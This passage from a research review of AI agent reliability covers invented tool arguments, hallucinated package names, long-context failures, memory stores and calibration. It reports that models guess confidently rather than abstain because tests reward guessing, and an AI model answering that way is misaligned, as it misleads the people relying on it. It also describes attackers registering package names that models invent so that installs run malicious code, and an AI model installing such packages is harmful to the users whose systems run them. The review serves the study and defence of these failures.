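A few lines of instruction made a large difference, so these models could often detect a gap but did not act on it by default. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, did not ask a single right question under the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt named the faults in the test and gave worked examples of them, so an agent in real use would probably gain less. GPT-4o asked the right question in 90 per cent of the cases with missing information but made the right calls in only 58 per cent.

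Wang and colleagues argue that models fill in missing values because they are trained to predict the next token. This explanation fits the way a model writes a call, but they did not test it by comparing models with different training. The results with Ask-when-Needed suggest that this tendency is at least easy to reduce.

### Invented packages

Invented values are hard to count on a large scale because someone has to know the right value. Names of software packages are an exception. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding agent that runs `pip install` with a made-up name has called a real tool with an invented value, and anyone can look the name up in the registry.

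Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. They took some of the prompts from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and had a language model write the rest from descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages in each language. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

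Researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times, and 43 per cent of the invented names appeared in every rerun, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also suggests that random token selection is not the main cause. Across eight models, 24.7 per cent of the Python packages were invented under normal settings, compared with 19.3 per cent under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered the rate to 11.5 per cent.

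Installing a package that does not exist normally produces an error message. Because the invented names recur, an attacker can register one in advance, and the installation then succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the November 2026 version, which replaces his earlier figures, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages the models named were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8 per cent, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed. All five models had 104 invented names in common. Someone had registered about 1 per cent of the invented names within six months, and one of the registered packages contained malware.

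Churilov also had to correct his own method. Earlier versions checked package names against old lists and marked some correct code as wrong, because a package can be installed under one name and used in code under another. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's measured error rate by about a fifth. If the 2024 figures contain similar mistakes, the older models were better than they looked, and the comparison overstates the newer models' improvement.

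These rates describe code that a model writes in one go. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will usually see the error and can choose a different one.

### What software can rule out

Constrained decoding prevents some faulty calls while the model is writing them. At each step, software works out the set $V_i$ of tokens that could still lead to a call that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

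$$P'(y_i = t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(y_i = t)}{\sum_{u \in V_i} P(y_i = u)} & \text{if } t \in V_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If `search_flights` is the only function in the schema, the model can't write `find_flights`, even if it gave that name a high probability. It also can't use an undefined argument such as `from_city` or put a word where a date belongs. If only a few values make sense, such as economy or business class, the developer can list them in the schema, and the model has to choose one.

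Constrained decoding accepts any well-formed date, whether or not the customer mentioned it. It can even hide missing information, since a model without the date might otherwise omit it and get an error message. Under the constraint, the model must fill in a required date once it has started the call. The developer can make the argument optional or allow the value "unknown", though the model still has to use that option instead of a plausible date. Constrained decoding also doesn't detect a needless call or a date that the customer gave but has since changed.

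*PackMonitor* (2026) applies the same idea to packages, checking names during decoding to eliminate invented ones. A registered package can still be the wrong one for the job. An attacker may also have registered it because models kept inventing its name, which is why Spracklen and colleagues consider a simple registry check insufficient.

### Valid calls in a sandbox that is not empty

The Berkeley leaderboard compares syntax trees without running the calls, so it can detect a wrong name but not the effect of a valid call on a real account. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sandbox in which calls have consequences. Its seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service, flight booking and stock trading, offer more than 300 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Many tools depend on others. For example,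 an agent may have to find a recipient's ID and unblock the contact before it can send a message. A number called the seed determines the applications' starting data and which calls fail at random, so researchers can repeat a run exactly.

The researchers wrote 47 tasks by hand. After each run, software compares the final state of the sandbox with the correct one. Let $T$ be the number of items that should change, $M$ the number the agent changed correctly, and $M_b$ the number it changed that should have stayed the same. The software computes

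$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T},$$

and the agent succeeds only if $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$. An agent that makes four required changes and one unwanted one has $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0.25$, and fails. This is stricter than giving credit for the parts that went right, but it matches what a customer would want from someone using her account.

| | Tasks completed correctly | Malformed calls per task | Well-formed calls that failed, per task |
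|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 0 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown only 30 tools | 13.5% | 0.55 | 6.45 |

Malformed calls include those with invented function names or arguments that break the schema. They had almost disappeared when the agent could see all the tools, except in the small Llama model. They came back when Gemini 3 Flash saw only the 30 tools whose descriptions were closest to the request. This selection often left out tools that the task required but the request did not mention. In Kokane and colleagues' work, models also invented more functions when the request did not match the tools.

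Some well-formed calls failed, such as requests for a user ID that does not exist. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.68 such failures per task and the volunteers 0.51, a difference too small to explain most of the gap between 55 and 94 per cent. Some agents gave up too soon. GPT-5.1 in particular often stopped after an error that a second attempt might have fixed. In other runs, the calls worked but did the wrong thing.

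Li and colleagues call the most common failure in their analysis the "clean-slate" bias, in which the agent assumes that the applications start out empty. In one example, the agent has to buy certain items, but the shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items and checks out without looking in the cart, so it buys the banana as well. Each call is valid and uses real values, but the agent could have avoided the mistake with one more call to check the cart.

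The volunteers used the same tools and instructions, but there were only three of them, and each of the 47 tasks counts for about two percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher, but the banana would still pass every check of names and types.

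## Long context windows and external memory stores, 2023–2025

Developers tried to reduce forgetting by enlarging the context window, so that an agent's whole history would fit in the prompt, and by building external stores that the agent could search. By early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, and Meta's Llama 4 later offered ten million, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Agents still forgot things, because a model can fail to use a fact in its prompt, and a store helps only if the right record is saved and later retrieved.

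### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether models could use everything in a long prompt. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with its answer in a known Wikipedia paragraph. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

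With 20 passages, the prompt came to roughly 3,000 tokens, which fitted easily into every model's window.

| Accuracy (%) | No passages | Right passage alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat 13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
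| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when the passage containing the answer came first. When that passage came tenth, the model scored lower than it did with no passages. A version with a context window four times as large scored almost exactly the same as the original at each position, so the larger window did not make the model better at using its prompt.

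Position explains only part of the loss, though it is what people usually remember from the study. Adding the other 19 passages lowered every model's score by at least 12 points, even with the right passage in the best position. Claude 1.3's score fell by 16 points, and moving the right passage from the best position to the worst lowered it by about 4 more.

The position effect may arise because these models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process the passages without it. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simpler task, in which the model had to find a random identifier in a list and return the value paired with it. With 300 pairs, the larger-window GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.6 per cent at its worst position. When the researchers put the identifier both before and after the list, it scored 100 per cent. But the same change barely helped with the Wikipedia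 questions, so reading order can't be the full explanation.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes models' difficulty using information in the middle of long texts to training that never teaches them that any part of a text may matter. It reports that training a small model on questions whose answers lay in short segments of long texts largely overcame the problem. The effect of position also varies. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

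### Context rot

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a common test of long context windows, researchers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long document and ask the model about it. By 2025, leading models had close to perfect scores. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the answer by matching words.

NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), a 2025 test, removes most of the overlap in wording between the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in that city. This is closer to what an agent faces, since a customer who said "check with me first" will not repeat those words when she later asks for a refund.

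Models did much worse on the NoLiMa benchmark as the text grew longer. Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, objects that 72.4 per cent of the benchmark's question pairs require outside knowledge, such as where an opera house stands. A low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as trouble with long text.

Chroma's own tests kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around them. The company wrote eight needles for each of two topics, some close in meaning to the question and others less so. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. The models generally did well on short inputs even when the needle and question were not very similar, but accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for the less similar pairs. Chroma called this decline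 "context rot". The position of the needle made no notable difference in this task.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An agent built on a GPT model would therefore be more likely to act on the professor's advice as if it were the classmate's.

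Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding, because a company that doubts long context windows may buy retrieval software instead. But it published its code, and university researchers reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

### Separating the causes

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the decline. The model may favour text in certain positions, similar text may distract it, or irrelevant text may dilute its attention.

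Attention is the mechanism through which earlier tokens influence the next one. The model gives each earlier token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. The relevant token gets a weight of 0.75 when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.09 when there are 30,000. Real models compute many sets of these weights and can score relevant tokens much higher, so the example shows only how dilution could happen.

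Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of input length from that of failed retrieval. They split short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding into the evidence and the question, then added as many as 30,000 tokens of filler. In a separate check, the model had to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 per cent. Across five models, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent.

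They then replaced the essays used as filler with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model. They also masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it at all, although it still took up positions between the evidence and the question. The last column below shows the loss for Llama, mostly on a task in which the model adds up three numbers from a list of 50.

| Filler | Distracting? | Takes a share of attention? | Separates evidence from question? | Loss in percentage points |
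|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, in between | Yes | Yes | Yes | 59 (at about 7,000 tokens) |
| Spaces, in between | Barely | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| Spaces, before the evidence | Barely | Yes | No | Up to 20, over all tasks |
| Masked tokens, in between | No | No | Yes | 50 |

The masking experiment is the most informative. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but it still lost 50 points. Neither distraction nor dilution can explain that loss. The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question, and Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models poorly prepared for some positions.

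Distance can't explain all of the loss either, because Llama also lost accuracy when the spaces came before the evidence and the question came right after it. But the model could attend to the spaces in that experiment, so dilution may have contributed. No single experiment removed both distance and dilution. "Length alone" is therefore a fair description of what users will see, but the loss probably has at least two causes. Masking itself may also have caused some of the loss in the experiments that used it, since a model is unlikely to have seen such input in training.

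Larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. One Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 4.8 on coding, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. Du and colleagues did not run the masking experiment on these models, so the evidence for a pure distance effect comes from two small open models.

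One remedy for errors on long inputs is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copy. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long sets of documents. The method works only if the model copies the right text, and it is often impossible to predict which early remark an agent will need later.

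### Paging memory in and out

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, gave a language model an external memory store at a time when GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens. They borrowed the design from operating systems, which can keep most of a computer's data on disk and move pieces into its limited working memory when a program needs them. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the working memory, and the language model moves the data by calling functions.

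The window has three parts: fixed instructions, a small notepad that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside it are two databases. Recall storage holds every message, and archival storage holds longer texts that the model chooses to save. With an 8,000-token window and the thresholds that Packer and colleagues give as examples, the system works like this:

1. A message arrives. The software adds it to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
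2. When the prompt reaches 5,600 tokens, or 70 per cent of the window, the software inserts a warning that space is running out. The model can now copy important facts to the notepad or to archival storage.
3. At 8,000 tokens, the software removes about 4,000 tokens of messages from the queue. It writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages, and puts it at the front.
4. If the model later needs a removed message, it calls a search function. The results come back in pages, so that they don't overflow the window, and join the end of the queue.
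5. The model can request another turn straight away to read the next page or search again. Otherwise it waits for the next message or timed event.

Recall storage keeps every message, but a message removed from the context window may go unused, because the model has to detect that the message is needed and then search for it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly on its own and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 35.3 to 93.4 per cent.

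These gains seem overstated. The models without MemGPT saw only a summary of the conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. The five conversations had about a dozen messages each, so all of them should have fit in the prompt. Packer and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's window held about 140 messages and GPT-4 Turbo's about 2,600, but they reported no comparison with all five conversations in the prompt. MemGPT was also instructed to give its best guess, while the other models were instructed to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information. The scoring counted "I don't remember" as wrong, which penalised abstention.

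In other tests, the right document was often far down the search results, and MemGPT frequently stopped paging through them before reaching it. Another task required a chain of look-ups, in which each value could be the key to the next. MemGPT with GPT-4 followed chains of up to four look-ups beyond the first. With the newer GPT-4 Turbo, it began to fail at two because it made too few look-ups.

### Tests of long-term memory

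LoCoMo, a 2024 test, includes questions about long conversations between two invented characters, spread over many sessions. Some questions need one fact from the conversation, some need several, and others concern the order of events or need outside knowledge. A fifth group has no answer in the conversation, so the right response is to abstain.

Many published LoCoMo scores leave out that fifth group. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) excludes it on the grounds that most of the systems it compares do not support such questions. *AMA* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) also use only the remaining 1,540 questions, 841 of which need just one fact. A system could therefore score well on these questions even if it invents an answer whenever it has no relevant memory.

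LoCoMo is also short by current standards. The ten conversations in *AMA*'s set average about 16,600 tokens, and the 50 that *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes average about 9,200. A modern context window could hold a conversation of either length many times over, so a high score shows that a memory store kept the facts, but not that the store was needed.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used much longer chat histories, closer to those an assistant handles. Its 500 questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the information is missing. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens of chat per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million. The simulated user often reveals a fact in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance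 rather than saying that she has bought a car.

Wu and colleagues first gave models only the sessions that contained the evidence, and then the full 115,000-token record. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.0 to 60.6 per cent, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The complete record was in the context window, so the drop could not have come from a memory system losing information.

In August 2024, human testers asked 97 questions to test two products with built-in memory, ChatGPT and Coze. They typed in histories of only three to six sessions and asked each question in a new session.

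| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full history in the prompt | 91.8 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 57.7 |
| Coze with GPT-4o | 33.0 |
| Coze with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7 |

With short histories, the memory systems did far worse than rereading the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record facts the user mentioned indirectly. The scores are historical, since both products have had two years to improve, but they show that a memory store can lose information that would have fit easily in the context window.

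Wu and colleagues also compared ways of building a store. Reducing conversations to short facts lowered overall accuracy because details were lost, although it helped with questions that spanned several sessions. Keeping the original exchanges and using the extracted facts as extra search terms worked better. This raised the share of relevant records found by 9.4 per cent and accuracy by 5.4 per cent.

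### Four ways to lose one fact

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines four basic operations on a memory store: write, read, update and delete. An agent can fail at any of them, and it can also fail to use what it retrieves. A fact that the agent should remember may therefore never be written, be written wrongly, not be retrieved, or be retrieved but not used.

Suppose a customer of the airline has lived in Boston for years. While asking about baggage limits, she mentions that she has just moved to Denver. Two months later she writes from Chicago and asks for a flight home on Friday.

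In some failures, the update is **not written** to the store. The agent answers the baggage question but saves nothing about the move, so the store still lists Boston as her home in the later conversation. Most of Coze's failures were of this kind.

**Written wrongly.** The agent saves "customer is travelling to Denver with extra bags". The record looks reasonable, but the move has become a trip. ChatGPT's overwriting belongs here too, since an update can destroy a correct record. (Stale memory is a separate problem.)

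An agent may fail to retrieve a fact that is in its memory store. For example, the store may contain "customer moved to Denver", but the agent searches for "flight home from Chicago". Old bookings from Chicago rank higher, and the agent stops reading before it reaches the record of the move. MemGPT also stopped reading search results too early, and in the Smallville simulation the agent playing Tom failed to retrieve the record of the party invitation.

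An agent may fail to use a record that has been retrieved into its prompt. For example, the record about Denver may appear next to a dozen bookings to and from Boston, and the agent still searches for flights to Boston. GPT-4o got 13 per cent of LongMemEval's questions wrong even when its prompt contained only the relevant sessions. Asking it to take notes on each session before answering cut this to about 8 per cent.

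In each case, the agent calls `search_flights` with Boston as the destination. The call is well formed and returns real flights, so no error appears. A developer can't identify the cause from the final answer and has to check what the agent saved, then what the memory search returned, and then what was in the prompt.

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(W) \cdot P(C \mid W) \cdot P(R \mid C) \cdot P(U \mid R)$$

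Here $W$ means that the agent wrote a record, $C$ that the record is correct, $R$ that the search returned it, and $U$ that the model used it. If each stage works 95 per cent of the time, the agent gets the fact right about 81 per cent of the time, leaving aside lucky guesses.

The formula also shows the trade-off between the two remedies. Putting the complete history in the window makes the first three terms equal to 1 but lowers the last, as the drop from 87.0 to 60.6 per cent on LongMemEval illustrates. A store helps raise the last term by keeping the prompt short, but it can lower the first three. Rereading everything is probably better for a short history. A history of 1.5 million tokens will not fit in most windows, so the agent needs a store.

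### Results from 2026

Scores still fell as context length increased in November 2026, at least in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell from 36.7 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 per cent at 32,000. On an ordinary test with questions about documents, the same model fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 per cent, which fits the idea that word overlap had been hiding part of the problem. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes positions, raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5 and 29.1 per cent, but they still fell by about half between the two lengths.

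*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. The citation helps show whether a model that answered wrongly missed the needle or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. The title seems to contradict Du and colleagues, but they deliberately made the evidence easy to find. Finding the right text may well be the larger problem when the question and the evidence share few words.

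The most direct evidence on models with million-token windows still comes from Chroma's July 2025 tests. Chroma tested each model up to its maximum window, including GPT-4.1 at a million tokens, and accuracy fell as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, and their accuracy may decline more slowly.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now routinely summarise their history well before the context window is full, partly to avoid context rot. It cites advice from Anthropic to do so at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Shorter prompts also cost less, so the practice is only indirect evidence that context rot persists.

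## Whether a model knows what it does not know, 2022–2026

An agent may need a fact that was never in its prompt or its memory store. It has to detect that the fact is missing before it can look it up, ask for it or abstain. Language models can often estimate whether they will answer a question correctly, but they tend to guess even when they are unlikely to be right.

### Estimating the chance of being right

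A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are correct. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent should be correct. An inaccurate model can still be calibrated. A model that is right only 30 per cent of the time is calibrated if it gives each answer a probability of 30 per cent. Abstention depends on these probabilities, so a badly calibrated model will abstain at the wrong times.

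Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They began with multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each lettered option with how often it was correct. To get one figure, they sorted the predictions into ten groups of equal size and averaged the gaps:

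$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |\bar{p}_k - f_k|$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability in group $k$ and $f_k$ is the share of its predictions that were right. The largest models were well calibrated. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

Open questions have no list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues tried two other measures. One, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is given its own answer in a new prompt and has to label it true or false. This probability was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and reasonably well calibrated with 20. Answers that scored above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than the rest.

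P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output of the model to predict the fraction it got right, such as two-thirds for a question with 20 right answers. They measured how well the prediction separated questions the model could answer from those it could not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on trivia alone, the model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. On tasks other than trivia, the probabilities themselves were often badly off, usually too low. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, which is encouraging for agents.

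Most of these results come from models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained further on human feedback to act as an assistant. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed the problem in three tests.

Early chat models could also recognise many of their own errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false claim to justify it. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 87 per cent.

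Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times, as the ReAct researchers did to decide when to search Wikipedia. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning, so two wordings of the same answer count as one. They claim to detect only arbitrary errors, meaning those that change from one attempt to the next. The method would miss many invented package names, because models often repeat the same ones.

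### Why models guess anyway

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, tested DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such guesses to two stages of a model's development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can at best spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. It is then calibrated, since each date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but almost any date it produces will be wrong.

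To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge of other people's statements. They imagine a collection that is half true statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors. If this method misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the collection ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

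$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid responses and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off. For an unknown birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 falls just short of the cut-off of 1/364 each time, so it rejects every statement and misjudges the true half. With $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, at least 99.5 per cent of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

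How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the number missing from the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

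Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training often fails to do so because developers choose models by their scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no such credit, including SWE-bench, in which a software fix either passes or fails, and one gave partial credit.

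OpenAI's summary of the work for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| SimpleQA results (%) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Although both models are now old, the comparison is still a clear example of how an accuracy score leaves out the number of wrong answers.

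### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1 - p)L.$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$, the test therefore needs a penalty of

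$$L = \frac{t}{1-t},$$

because $L/(1+L)$ then equals $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for this case, which is a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the expected score from guessing is $p$. Even a random birthday then scores slightly more on average than "I don't know", so guessing is always the better choice. An agent faces the same choice outside a test, except that the penalty is the harm a mistake causes. Quoting the wrong baggage limit does less harm than cancelling the wrong flight, so the agent should need more confidence to cancel a flight than to quote a limit.

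The rule only helps if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90 per cent when it is really 60 per cent will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in four leading models of late 2025 (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, 2026). They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

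| SimpleQA scores (out of 100) | Accuracy: alone → with remedy | Right minus wrong: alone → with remedy | Right minus wrong, told the rule: alone → with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, even without the remedy. When the penalty was 3 or 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, although the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

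### Objections to the argument

OpenAI argues that more knowledge or better search won't solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Others have argued that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, in which case changing the tests would achieve little. According to Kalai and colleagues, this applies only to models fresh from pretraining, since a program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a program would be nearly useless, so the question is how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. On SimpleQA the loss looks small, since GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions and was only two percentage points less accurate than o4-mini.

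Invented academic references are harder for the theory to explain. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as journals, reference lists and its authors' web pages, so few references should be missing from the training text, but models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that their formula gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. On this account the theorem still holds, but counting rare facts won't reliably predict where a model goes wrong.

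Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A good assistant can also hedge or ask a question. A larger limitation is that their experiment changed only the prompts and scoring of finished models. It shows that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but nobody trained the same model under both kinds of grading, so it is unclear how much guessing the tests cause.

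### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a test in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote them from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50 per cent. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

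$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes questions that the model answered correctly, so the rate measures what the model does when it lacks the right answer. A model with a high rate may still give few wrong answers overall.

When *AA-Omniscience* launched, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent respectively (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). By April 2026 the highest accuracy was 57 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44.

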